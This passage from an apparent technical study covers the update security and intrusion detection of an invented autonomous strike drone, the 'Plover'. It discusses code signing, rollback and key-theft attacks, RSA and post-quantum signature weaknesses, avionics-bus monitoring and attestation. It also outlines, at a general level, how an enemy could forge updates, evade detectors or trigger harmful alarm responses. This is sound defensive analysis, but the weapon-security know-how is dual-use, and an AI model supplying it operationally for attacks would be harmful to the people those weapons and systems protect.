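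In the British system, the official who accepts the security risk also answers for the budget and the schedule. If a patch would delay an exercise, the same person has to weigh the patch against the delay, which is a weakness. The American system has a separate authorizing official, who has less reason to favour the schedule but also less reason to hurry. Independent testers could offset the British weakness, as long as the project has to publish their findings within the ministry and can't quietly overrule them.

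### When a patch needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention software updates, so it does not specify when a patched weapon counts as a new one.

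The International Committee of the Red Cross advised in 2006 that states should review an existing weapon again if they modify it in a way that alters its function. This is a sensible test for the Plover. The length check restores what the message reader was supposed to do, so a lawyer has nothing new to assess. A lawyer should review a model that recognises missile launchers, because it gives the weapon new targets. A lawyer should also review the retraining for camouflage netting if it changes how often the Plover mistakes a civilian lorry for a radar vehicle, because the law requires attackers to distinguish between the two.

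The new datalink timeout is the hardest of the three to review. It lets the Plover attack on weaker evidence while the operator cannot stop it, but nobody intended to change what the weapon does, and a lawyer who read only the patch description would probably see no legal issue. Engineers would have to discover the effect and explain it before a lawyer could judge it, so legal review depends on good testing.

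The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The 2023 directive requires a legal review of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and this requirement sets no minimum size for a modification. Read literally, it would require a lawyer to review every patch, which would waste time on most patches that add a length check. An army could instead have its lawyers set limits in advance, for example on the types of target, the area of operation and the rate of mistaken identifications. Engineers could then install patches that stay within those limits and send the lawyers any that don't. The rate of mistaken identifications would have to be measured in tests under realistic conditions, since a model that performs well on old pictures may perform badly in a new country.

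International talks have produced less on security maintenance than on legal review. The 2019 cybersecurity principle, one of 11 from the UN talks in Geneva, applies to states "developing or acquiring new weapons systems". A government could check a weapon's security once, before buying it, then leave it unpatched for 25 years and still follow that wording. Another principle calls for risk assessments and measures to reduce risk during design, development, testing and deployment, which comes closer to covering a weapon's whole life but doesn't mention maintenance either. The states gave their group of government experts until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons.

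## Delivering updates that an enemy cannot forge

After officials approve the Plover's length check, the manufacturer puts it on the update server, and from there it has to reach 400 aircraft. An enemy who took over this channel could send one forged update to the whole fleet without needing a vulnerability in the mission computer. The aircraft would install it like any other update, and it could then change the search area, the rules for releasing missiles or anything else the software controls.

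### The "1001" breach

In July 2025 attackers broke into servers that distributed software for Russian military drones. The software, called "1001", replaces the firmware, or built-in software, on drones made by the Chinese company DJI. It removes DJI's height and distance limits and its no-fly zones, and lets the drones fly without satellite navigation so that false signals can't mislead them. The drones are remotely operated rather than autonomous, but 1001's developers, a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front, deliver it much as the Plover's manufacturer delivers its updates. Service centres install it from special laptops, called terminals, which receive new versions from a remote server.

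Almost everything public about the breach comes from the group's statements on the messaging service Telegram. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reported the group's account that intruders entered the servers, displayed false messages on the terminals and then disabled the system. The group told operators to disconnect their terminals and called the risk of malicious code in the firmware "extremely low". Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network* reported that the group later said it had found no changes in the firmware installed during the week before the attack. No outsider has publicly confirmed that. It is also unclear how the intruders got in and how long they had access. If they had access for more than a week, the check may not have gone back far enough.

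Nobody had claimed responsibility when these accounts appeared. Shakirov, a visiting scholar at Tufts University, thought Ukrainian intelligence was a reasonable guess but called this part of the analysis speculative. Ukraine's military intelligence had claimed a similar attack on another Russian firmware project in February 2024. Kyiv Post, apparently describing that attack, reported that the Russian military lost access to its drones. In Shakirov's account, users couldn't update their drone controllers, which is a much smaller effect.

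The group claimed to have modified 250,000 drones by the end of May 2025, or about 560 a day that spring. Sam Bendett, an analyst of Russian drones, had called its earlier figures unverifiable. If the group's figures are right, each day without terminals delayed about 560 drones, but The Record later described the disruption as brief. Tampered firmware could have done much more harm, since a week of undetected tampering at that pace would have affected about 3,900 drones. The attackers could evidently send text to the terminals, but it is not publicly known whether the terminals or the drones would have rejected forged firmware.

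### From the build server to the aircraft

The Plover's update begins on a build server, a computer that compiles the approved source code into a finished program. The server calculates the program's hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one bit of the program changes the hash, and no one knows a practical way to make a different program with the same hash.

Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to software so that a device can check who issued the software and that nobody has altered it. The manufacturer uses a private key to make the signature from the software's hash. Every Plover carries the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. The private key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data without revealing the key.

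If an intruder on the build server adds malicious code to a program before it is signed, the signature will still be valid. The army can guard against this by having two separately run servers compile the same source code with the same tools. The signing staff then sign the program only if both servers produce identical copies, so an intruder would have to tamper with both in the same way.

Signed updates can travel by routes that the army doesn't fully trust, because the aircraft will detect any alteration. Radio is the quickest route, delivering a 40-megabyte update in less than three minutes at two megabits a second. But a Plover in a sealed container has its radio off, and a function that accepts software by radio gives an enemy another program to attack. A maintenance laptop works without a radio link, but someone has to take it to each aircraft. An infected laptop can't alter the update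 without detection, but it can still attack the software that runs the maintenance port. The manufacturer may also encrypt the update so that someone who intercepts it can't find the flaw it fixes by comparing it with the old version.

When the update arrives, the Plover copies it into its own storage, calculates the hash and checks the signature against the public key. It also confirms that the update is meant for its model and hardware. The copying must come first because if the aircraft checked the file on the laptop and then read it again to install it, a malicious laptop could supply a genuine file for the check and a forged one for the installation.

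The Plover has two slots for copies of its software. Version 11 stays in the first slot while the aircraft writes version 12 into the second and restarts from there. The new version then tests itself, for instance by reading the gyroscopes and exchanging messages with the flight-control computer. If the test fails or the program freezes, a timer restarts the aircraft from the first slot. A power cut during installation damages only the new copy. Without the second slot, a failed update could leave the aircraft unable to start until technicians removed the computer. However, the second slot requires extra storage and keeps the old version on board with its vulnerability, so an enemy who can make the new version fail may be able to bring the old one back.

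Secure boot repeats the signature check each time the computer starts. The first program to run and a public key are stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. The first program checks the second before running it, the second checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the mission software. If an enemy bypasses the update procedure and writes altered software directly to the storage chip, the computer won't run it. But an intruder who exploits the message reader in flight changes a program that has already passed the check, so secure boot offers no protection until the next restart. The army also can't patch a flaw in the first program. Attestation is a separate process in which a device proves to an outside party what software it is running.

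### Old versions, withheld versions and stolen keys

The signature on an old version of the software stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in that version. An enemy can therefore try to reinstall the old version, which is called a rollback attack. Suppose version 12 adds the length check. An enemy with a captured copy of version 11 could use an infected laptop to install it on a repaired Plover and then exploit the missing check.

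A hardware version counter that can only go up prevents an enemy from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. Once version 12 has passed its self-test, the aircraft raises the counter to 12 and rejects anything lower. If it raised the counter before the test, a failed update would leave it with no version it was allowed to start. After the counter rises, the army can't go back to version 11, even if version 12 turns out to have a serious fault. The manufacturer would have to add version 12's security fix to version 11 and release the result as version 13. Many designs therefore use a separate security counter, which rises only when an update repairs a serious flaw.

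An enemy can also keep a weapon vulnerable without installing anything. Someone who controls the laptop or the server can withhold version 12 and keep offering version 11, which has a valid signature and matches the counter. Expiry dates help expose this. The manufacturer regularly signs a short statement such as "version 12 is the newest; this statement expires on 14 March". If the Plover has no newer statement on 15 March, it warns the technicians, who then have a reason to look for the missing update.

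Counters and expiry dates don't help if an enemy steals the only signing key, because the thief can sign any version number and any date. The thief could also give a malicious update the highest number the counter can hold, and the Plover would then reject every genuine update.

Requiring several signatures limits the damage from one stolen key. Suppose the manufacturer, the army's software office and an independent test laboratory each hold a key, and the Plover accepts an update only with valid signatures from two of the three. If an enemy steals the manufacturer's key and signs a malicious version 14, the aircraft finds only one valid signature and rejects the update. Its software has to count different keys rather than signatures, or the enemy could attach the same signature twice. Once the army discovers the theft, the other two holders sign a new list of keys without the stolen one.

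Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen during the Plover's service life, and each holder has a 5% chance of being unable to sign on a given day. If these events are independent, the chance that an enemy obtains at least two keys is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The same sum gives the chance that the army can't get two signatures.

| Rule | Enemy can forge an update | Army cannot release an update that day |
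|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three keys | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three keys | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two of three keys makes forgery less likely than relying on a single key, and makes urgent repairs easier to release. Requiring all three prevents more forgeries but makes urgent repairs harder to release. The figures depend heavily on the key holders failing independently. If all three use the same model of signing device, and there is a 1% chance that an enemy finds a flaw exposing every key, the chance of forgery under the two-of-three rule rises to about 1.7%. An enemy could also deceive all three holders at once by infecting a build server they all trust.

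A plain two-of-three rule would also let the Plover's manufacturer and the test laboratory release an update without the army. NSPM-11 requires the American government to prevent companies from materially changing the military's AI systems without the government's approval. The aircraft could instead require the army's signature and one other, but an urgent patch would then have to wait whenever the army's key was unavailable.

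### The Update Framework, Uptane and SUIT

The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of work at the University of Washington in 2009, combines these defences. Its designers assumed that attackers would eventually break into any update server, so they divided authority among keys for different jobs.

| Role | What its holders sign | Usual place for the keys | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
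| **Root** | the list of keys for every role | offline, with several holders | replace all the other keys |
| **Targets** | the hash and size of each update | offline | approve malicious software, but deliver it only with the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| **Snapshot** | the current version of every targets list | often online | with the timestamp key, offer outdated combinations of files |
| **Timestamp** | a short-lived statement of the newest snapshot | online | conceal new updates for a while |

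The server uses the timestamp key every day or even every hour, so the key has to be online, which makes it the easiest one to steal. Someone who steals it can withhold updates but can't make the Plover accept a forged one. The root keys are much more dangerous to lose, but their holders need them only to change the list of keys, perhaps once a year, so they can keep them in separate safes.

Uptane adapts TUF to cars. Like a Plover, a car contains many computers from different suppliers, and some can do only simple checks. Uptane keeps signed information in two repositories. The image repository lists every genuine release, and its keys stay offline. The director repository uses online keys to sign a list of releases for each vehicle to install, based on the vehicle's signed report of what it already has. The vehicle's main computer installs a release only if the information about it in both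 repositories matches. Someone who steals only the director's keys can therefore send a vehicle the wrong genuine software, which can still be harmful, but can't make the main computer install a new malicious program. Uptane lets less capable computers check only the director's signature, so they have less protection if someone steals those keys.

The director would also make it easy for the army to patch the 100 Plovers near the enemy first. But the director would need recent reports from each aircraft, and an enemy who read those reports would learn which aircraft were still vulnerable.

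The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, addressed smaller devices in its SUIT project, short for Software Updates for Internet of Things. A SUIT manifest is a compact signed file that lists an update's hash, the device model it is for, where to store the program, a sequence number to prevent rollback and any conditions the device must check first. The manifest can travel by radio, cable or memory card. SUIT mainly standardises the instructions for a single update, while TUF and Uptane focus on who may issue updates and how to recover from stolen keys. An army could use a SUIT manifest inside a TUF-style system.

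### Weapons without a link or a trusted clock

All these designs work best on devices that contact a server often. The Plover can enforce expiry dates only if its clock is right, and it normally sets the clock from navigation satellites. An enemy who imitates the satellites' signals could set the clock back so that an expired statement seems valid, or forward so that the aircraft rejects genuine updates as expired. In a sealed container, the clock's battery may run out, and the clock may restart at its factory setting.

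A version counter cannot block every outdated update, because it records only what the aircraft has already installed. Suppose a Plover goes into storage with version 8 and comes out four years later, when version 20 is current and there is a widely known exploit for version 12. An enemy could get the aircraft to accept version 12, because its signature is genuine and its number is higher than the counter. The IETF's SUIT threat list describes this attack on devices that have been offline for a long time. It recommends giving updates an expiry time, which the aircraft needs a secure clock to check.

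If the laptop can reach a network, the Plover can get the time from a trusted server. The aircraft generates a random number, which the laptop sends to the server. The server signs that number together with the current time, so an enemy can't reuse an earlier answer. On a ship without a connection, the army could use a tamper-resistant clock that signs the time in the same way, but anyone who altered that clock could deceive every aircraft on the ship.

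The Plover can also store the latest time given in any signed message it has received. If it installed an update signed on 1 March 2031, it can reject any clock reading before that date. This limits how far an enemy can turn the clock back, but it doesn't show how much time has passed since that date.

The army also has to decide what happens when a statement expires. A phone might refuse to install anything until it reaches the server. It is safer for a Plover to warn its crew and let a commander decide whether to fly. If the aircraft refused to fly, an enemy could ground the fleet by blocking updates, without breaking any cryptography, and the "1001" attackers showed that switching off servers may be feasible. The army must also choose how long each statement lasts. With a one-week limit, an enemy can hide a new version for only a week, but units at sea will get constant false alarms and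 may start ignoring them. A 180-day limit causes fewer false alarms but lets an enemy hide an urgent fix for almost six months.

Technicians can partly compensate for this by getting the newest version number through a separate channel, such as a signed order, and comparing it with the number on the aircraft's display. The enemy would then have to corrupt both channels.

Long storage also complicates key changes. In TUF, the holders of the old root keys approve each new list of trusted keys, so a returning aircraft has to go through every list it missed, in order. If an enemy has stolen enough of the old root keys that the aircraft still trusts, it can send the aircraft a false series of lists that ends with the enemy's own keys. The aircraft can't tell the two series apart, so technicians should install the current list from a source they have checked themselves.

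### Why signing keys age

Signatures can also become forgeable through advances in mathematics and computing, even if nobody steals a key. RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s that many older devices use, is a simple example. As *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains, the public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q, and a second number e. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate

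φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1)

and then the private key d, for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by φ(N).

With p = 5 and q = 11, N is 55 and φ(N) is 40. If e is 3, d is 27, because 3 × 27 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. To sign a message represented by the number 2, the owner calculates 2²⁷, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 18. To check the signature, a device calculates 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. Anybody can factor 55 and then sign like the owner, so a real N has hundreds of digits.

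A 1,024-bit RSA key was once considered safe. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the cost of factoring one at about $30 million of computing at market prices. That would be too much for most criminals but not for a state that wanted to control 400 armed aircraft. Factoring a 2,048-bit key remains about 100 billion times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

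In September 2026, one group of researchers also forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures without the private key, using 1,380 core-years of computing (the work of one processor core for 1,380 years). Schneier points out in *New Attack Against RSA* that the underlying research dates from 2007 and that the attack works only on signatures without padding, the fixed formatting that most systems add before signing.

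In November Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced two further results from AI agents working with cryptographers. The agents repeated the forgery in 3.2 days with 391 core-years of computing, according to a Russian report on the papers, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026). Most of the gain came from better code and organisation rather than new mathematics. DeepMind's work also weakened Schneier's second point, because one common form of padding no longer makes the attack harder if the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes in the block to be signed.

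The attacker still first has to get the signing device to answer about four billion chosen requests, which would take 46 days at 1,000 a second. The Plover's signing device handles a few releases a month, so its owners could hardly miss this if they kept a log. The attack also fails if the device calculates the hash itself instead of accepting one from outside, which is a good reason to configure it that way. DeepMind tested the forgery on a simulated signing device, with a test problem it had chosen in advance.

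DeepMind's other result is a method for factoring many keys. Antipov reports that after shared preparation, which costs about as much as breaking one key, each further 1,024-bit key could be about 30 times cheaper to break. If one key costs $30 million, ten would cost about $40 million instead of $300 million. The saving is theoretical because nobody has yet implemented the method. It would most help an enemy attacking several types of old weapon at once. Kovacs reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. However, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) noted that September's forgery method lowers the estimated security of these keys in some uses.

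The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long prohibited making new signatures with 1,024-bit keys, but it still allows devices to check old signatures made with them. A weapon built 20 years ago may be unable to check stronger signatures, particularly if its key is stored in memory that cannot be changed.

### Signatures for a quantum era

A large quantum computer could break both common types of digital signature, 2,048-bit RSA and elliptic-curve. Nobody has built one big enough yet, but estimates of the size needed are falling. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that several years ago experts thought breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take tens of millions of physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine, and that estimates have since dropped. A Plover delivered in 2026 should still be flying in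 2051, so the signatures on its updates have to withstand the computers of that year.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lists the replacement algorithms it has approved for national security systems in its Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). Its 2022 timetable calls for software and firmware signing to favour the new algorithms by 2025 and use them exclusively by 2030. New equipment generally has to comply from 1 January 2027.

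CNSA 2.0 allows two closely related hash-based schemes for signing software, LMS and XMSS. Both build on a way to sign a single bit. The owner picks two secret random numbers and publishes their hashes, then reveals the first number to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed number and check it against the published hash, but a forger would have to work backwards from a hash to find the secret number. LMS and XMSS use a more compact version of this and combine many one-time keys into a tree with a single short public key at the top.

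The security of these schemes depends only on the strength of the hash function, which cryptographers have studied for decades and which quantum computers are not expected to break. Checking a signature also takes little code, so the method suits the unchangeable first program in secure boot. But each one-time key can safely sign only once. If the owner uses it for two different updates, the two signatures reveal extra secret numbers that an enemy may be able to combine into a forgery. The signing device must therefore keep an exact record of used keys, and staff must never restore it from an old backup. A tree with ten levels provides 1,024 signatures, too few for one a week over the Plover's 25 years, but a tree with 15 levels provides 32,768.

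ML-DSA, the other approved method, has no such limit and can sign messages and identity certificates as well as software. Its security depends on the difficulty of solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A signature in the version that CNSA 2.0 requires takes about 4.6 kilobytes, compared with 128 bytes for 1,024-bit RSA. That adds little to a 40-megabyte update, but it may not fit in the fixed memory of an old boot program.

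AI has recently raised doubts about lattice problems. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its researchers, working with an AI model, had developed an attack that halved the effective key size of HAWK, a lattice signature scheme NIST was then considering. On 30 November the company published papers on lattices that included a new quantum algorithm for certain structured problems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat to cryptography, but researchers expect attacks to improve. CNSA 2.0 still approves ML-DSA as a post-quantum method, one designed to resist quantum computers.

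ML-DSA is still much safer than old RSA, but there is now a stronger case for hash-based signatures in the parts of a weapon that can't be replaced. Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer, warned of a more ordinary danger, that new post-quantum signature software will contain exploitable bugs, and argued for combining post-quantum signatures with elliptic-curve ones. If the Plover requires both, an enemy without a quantum computer can't forge an update just by exploiting a bug in the new scheme. The extra check adds little overhead, but its code could contain bugs of its own.

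On 2 December 2026, weeks before the January deadline, the NSA called for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography. It cited AI companies' disclosures about cryptography now in use, but it named neither the companies nor the affected systems (Faisal, *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings*, 2026). Mowshowitz attributes the alarm to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers (*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, 2026). A joint statement said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (EconoTimes, *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). Without details, outsiders can't judge whether the findings affect the signatures on weapon updates.

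The NSA urged owners to build systems whose cryptography they can replace, as Otto reported. It also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A Plover with only an RSA key in its unchangeable memory would have this problem, and replacing the chip in 400 aircraft would take far longer than an ordinary update.

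If the memory is rewritable, the manufacturer can use the old key to sign one last update that installs the new key and removes the old one. It must do this before an enemy learns to forge the old signatures. After that, a Plover that missed the update can't distinguish the army's new key from the enemy's.

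## Detecting an intrusion in a weapon that is in use

Signature checks do not stop an intruder who exploits the Plover's missing length check in flight. In the invented timetable, it takes 1,284 days to find that flaw and repair the last aircraft. Until then, the army can only watch for signs that somebody is exploiting it. These may appear in the messages between the aircraft's computers, the behaviour of its programs, its sensor readings, and the logs that technicians copy after landing. The public experiments on detecting them were done in avionics laboratories and on open-source autopilots, not on autonomous weapons in service.

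### Messages on the data bus

A data bus is a shared cable that an aircraft's devices use to exchange messages. Many military aircraft use MIL-STD-1553, a standard from the 1970s. One computer, the bus controller, sends commands on a fixed schedule, and the other devices transmit only in reply. The standard has no authentication, so a device can't check who sent a command. Rogers and Rasmussen, in *Targeted Detection for Attacks on the MIL-STD-1553 Bus*, warn that a single malicious message could disable a device or engage a weapon.

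Suppose the Plover has such a bus, with the mission computer as its controller. In normal flight, the mission computer reads a position from the navigation receiver 50 times a second and then polls the other devices, always in the same order. A monitor trained on this schedule raises an alarm if a command arrives during a normally silent gap, or if a release command appears while the aircraft is still flying to the search area. An intruder who controls the mission computer could keep to the schedule and change only the messages' contents, which is much harder to detect.

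*Use of Hardware Fingerprinting for Intrusion Detection in Avionics Systems* (Babir, 2025), a master's thesis at the Middle East Technical University, explains why detecting intrusions takes more than one kind of monitor. An extra device changes the voltage on the cable even if it sends nothing. Small manufacturing defects also give each transmitter's signals a distinctive shape, or hardware fingerprint, which can reveal that someone has replaced a device. But a genuine device that runs malicious software keeps its fingerprint and leaves the voltage unchanged, so a monitor has to check the timing, order and contents of the messages to catch it.

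In *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus* (2017), Stan, Elovici and colleagues tested a detector against several staged attacks and on data from a real system. In *AnoMili* (2022), Levy, Maman and colleagues combined all three kinds of monitor, tested them on two sets of real 1553 hardware, and reported detection rates above 99.45% with few false alarms.

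Babir's experiment shows how much such figures depend on the test. He recorded signals in a helicopter's integration laboratory, a ground facility with the same devices as the aircraft. An oscilloscope took 300 voltage readings of the short synchronisation signal that begins each command or reply. In one attack, a rogue bus controller sent commands during idle gaps, and in the other, a radio of the same model replaced the original.

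Four machine-learning methods made no mistakes in either test, but Babir had trained them on signals from the attacking device, which an army would rarely have in advance. Babir trained three other methods only on signals from legitimate devices. In the rogue-controller test, all three caught all 120 malicious signals, but the first also flagged 7 of the 12,000 normal signals, the second 365 and the third 5,964. The third flagged so many partly because Babir had chosen a setting that leaves about half of the normal training signals outside the method's boundary.

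Even seven false alarms in 12,000 signals would be far too many in flight. If the Plover's bus carried 1,000 signals a second, the monitor would raise about 2,100 false alarms an hour. Engineers could require three suspicious signals in a row before an alarm, which would reduce the rate to about one false alarm in 1,400 hours if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a transmitter that has warmed up may look unfamiliar for minutes at a time. And if a single malicious message can fire a missile, waiting for a third suspicious signal may delay the alarm until it is too late to prevent the launch.

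The fingerprints were stable over seven and a half hours. At the end of that time, three of the four methods trained on the attacker's signals still made no errors, and the fourth missed six of 165 malicious signals. Babir did not test heat, vibration or years of wear. Whenever technicians replace a radio, they have to train the monitor on the new radio's fingerprint, so a dishonest technician could register a malicious device as genuine.

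Realistic data for such work is scarce. *ARINC 429 Cyber-vulnerabilities and Voltage Data in a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* (2024), a study of another avionics bus, notes that anyone developing a good detector must first build an avionics test bed or record data on an aircraft. Boards that only generate valid messages don't reproduce the signals of real instruments. The Plover's owners could record thousands of flights, although secrecy would probably keep outsiders from checking their results.

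### Program behaviour

The Plover's message reader takes messages from the radio, checks their format and passes on the contents. Normally it never starts another program or writes to the memory that holds the rules for releasing missiles, so the operating system can raise an alarm if it tries to do either. An intruder may avoid the alarm by using only functions that the message reader is allowed to call. For example, changing one corner of the search area could look like an ordinary instruction from the operator.

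Engineers can also check commands before they reach the vulnerable program. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) tested this with ArduPilot and PX4 on an emulated computer, where the message checker ran in isolation from the autopilot. The checker detected all three attacks, including one that exploited inaccurate limits on a value and one that broke a command's preconditions. However, the researchers chose the attacks themselves, and three are too few to estimate a detection rate.

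The checker added about a quarter of a millisecond of delay and 14 megabytes of memory use. Isolating the autopilot slowed PX4 much more, raising its delay from 1.0 to 6.7 milliseconds before the researchers added the checker. Such a delay hardly matters for an order to return to base, but it could matter for a signal to the control surfaces.

### Sensors and physical motion

The flight-control computer can predict the Plover's next position from its speed, its heading and the commands sent to the control surfaces. The difference between the measured and predicted positions is called the residual. In normal flight it stays near zero, apart from noise and gusts. If a false satellite signal suddenly moves the measured position by 50 kilometres, the residual jumps by about the same amount and the computer raises an alarm.

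An enemy can instead move the false position slowly. At half a metre per second, the error reaches three kilometres after 100 minutes, but the residual may stay small throughout because the computer keeps adjusting its estimate towards the false readings. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes how detectors that respond well to jumps can fail to raise an alarm for a long time during a slow drift. Adding up the residuals over several minutes would expose small errors that point the same way, although a steady wind or an ageing gyroscope can produce the same pattern.

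Other detectors monitor the whole flight. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combined 44 rules, covering the five main phases of a mission, with five statistical models that decide by majority vote. In simulated ArduPilot flights, the system detected 93.84% of anomalies on average across six types of fault, and over 99% of those caused by heavy wind and various sensor faults. The simulated faults were accidental, such as engine failures. An enemy who knows the 44 rules can try to stay within them, so the detection rate for attacks may be much lower.

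Limited computing power also makes detection harder, particularly on small drones. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) uses a neural network designed for sequences to look for anomalies in sensor readings and commands, and also measures the network's power consumption. A Plover can carry a bigger battery than a small drone, but its computers may be 25 years old by the end of its service life.

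None of these checks would detect that an intruder had moved the search boundary over a friendly base, because the Plover would fly there normally and its sensor readings would all agree. To detect the change, the aircraft has to compare the boundary with a signed copy of the operator's plan, stored where the mission computer can't rewrite it.

### Logs read after a mission

After landing, the technician can compare the aircraft's log with the ground station's. Normally every command in one appears in the other, and each change of state has a recorded cause. A command that the operator never sent, a ten-minute gap or an unexplained restart calls for an investigation. This works only if people treat these signs as a possible attack. In one test in GAO's 2018 review, the testers rebooted a system, but its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for it.

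An intruder in the mission computer may delete log entries or write false ones. Including in each entry a hash of the one before it makes this harder, because a changed entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. But an intruder who controls the logging program can recalculate all the hashes, so the aircraft should regularly send the latest one to a separate recorder that accepts new entries and never changes old ones. Even a perfect log reveals an attack only after the flight, and the log is lost if the aircraft crashes behind enemy lines.

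### Attestation

Attestation lets the ground station find out what software an aircraft has loaded without simply trusting that software's own report. On the Plover, it could work like this:

1. When the computer starts, each program calculates the hash of the next one before running it.
2. A tamper-resistant chip combines each new hash with the value already in one of its registers, hashes the two together and stores the result. Only the same programs in the same order produce the same final value.
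3. The ground station sends the aircraft a random number.
4. The chip signs the random number and the register's value with a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The ground station checks the signature and the random number, then compares the value with the one that version 12 of the software should produce.

The random number stops an intruder from replaying an answer the aircraft gave before the attack. Each chip needs its own key, because otherwise a hacked Plover could pass the question to a clean one and return its answer. *SoK: Runtime Integrity* (2024) lists three jobs for the trusted parts of such a system: measuring the software, storing the keys and signing the reports. If an enemy subverts any of these parts, the report becomes unreliable.

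Unlike secure boot, attestation helps with patching, because the army can use it to find out which of its 400 Plovers still have version 11. An infected maintenance laptop could display "genuine" whatever the chip had signed, so a separate, trusted machine should verify the report.

Attestation proves which software was loaded, but not that the software is free of flaws. A Plover with version 11 will correctly report version 11 and pass, even though that version lacks a length check. If an enemy exploits that flaw an hour into the flight, the register still holds the values from startup, so the aircraft passes again.

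Runtime attestation is meant to close this gap. Control-flow attestation records the path that a running program takes through its code, so the ground station can detect when an overlong message has diverted the message reader to instructions it would never normally reach. If the intruder changes only a corner of the search area, the path may stay the same. Data-flow attestation, which covers how the program handles its data, is more likely to expose that change. Both require more computing than a check at startup, and a Plover flying with its radio off can't report anything until it lands.

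### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose enemies get into Plovers 10 times in a million flight hours. The detectors catch 99% of intrusions and raise one false alarm per 1,000 hours. Over the million hours, crews will receive 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is true is

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Catching every intrusion would hardly change the chance that an alarm is real. That chance would rise to about 50% if false alarms fell to one per 100,000 hours, or in a war where the enemy broke into aircraft 100 times as often. An alarm near the front therefore deserves more weight than the same alarm on a training flight.

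To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below one per 100,000 hours, the army would need about 300,000 flight hours without a false alarm. If each Plover flies 500 hours a year, the fleet needs 18 months to fly that many, and a software update that changes normal behaviour may restart the count.

Requiring two detectors to agree before raising an alarm is a quick way to reduce false alarms. If a bus monitor and a sensor check each independently raise one false alarm per 1,000 hours, both will do so within a minute of each other only about once in 30 million hours. The actual rate could be higher because a lightning strike or a failing power supply could set off both. An intruder could also prevent a joint alarm by evading only one detector.

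Designers of intrusion detectors for drones face the same trade-off when they choose a threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a system by Mitchell and Chen that raises an alarm when a drone breaks set rules of behaviour. During testing, they adjusted it to balance false alarms against missed attacks. Crews who get too many warnings may stop responding to them. In another test that GAO reviewed, a weapon's intrusion detection system detected the testers' activity, but its status was always "red" and its operators had become used to the warnings.

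The harm from a false alarm depends on how the aircraft responds. At one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours, the fleet would have 200 a year. If each one sent the aircraft home, the army would lose about one six-hour flight in 170, which it could probably tolerate. But if each one shut down the engine in flight, half the fleet could crash in the first year. An automatic response to a single alarm therefore has to do little harm and be easy to reverse.

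### Responses that an enemy could provoke

An enemy who knows how the Plover responds to an alarm may set one off deliberately. The table compares five responses.

| Response | Advantage | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue and report** | A false alarm costs very little | Cause so many alarms that the crew ignores them, then attack |
| **Hand control to a simpler controller** | The aircraft flies on without the suspect software | Force the handover, then send false signals that the simpler software can't recognise |
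| **Refuse to fire** | A hacked aircraft can't launch its missiles at friendly troops | Set off an alarm near a target to protect it |
| **Return to base** | The army keeps the aircraft and can examine it | Clear the area of drones, or use false navigation signals to lead them elsewhere |
| **Shut down** | The intruder loses control of the aircraft | Make it crash, perhaps where enemy engineers can recover it |

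The simpler controller might only keep the Plover level and follow a stored route home. It needs its own processor and a switch that the suspect software can't operate, so that an intruder can't cancel the handover. The best way to block firing is to physically disconnect the missile-release circuit, because a hacked mission computer could bypass a block that existed only in its own software.

For the Plover, the best response to strong evidence of an intrusion is probably to block the missiles, hand over control and fly home. But if any malformed radio message counted as strong evidence, the enemy could keep every Plover away by putting a cheap transmitter beside each radar vehicle. The aircraft should therefore only discard and report such messages. The enemy would find it much harder to make the message reader try to rewrite the release rules without breaking in, so if it does try, a stronger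 response is justified.

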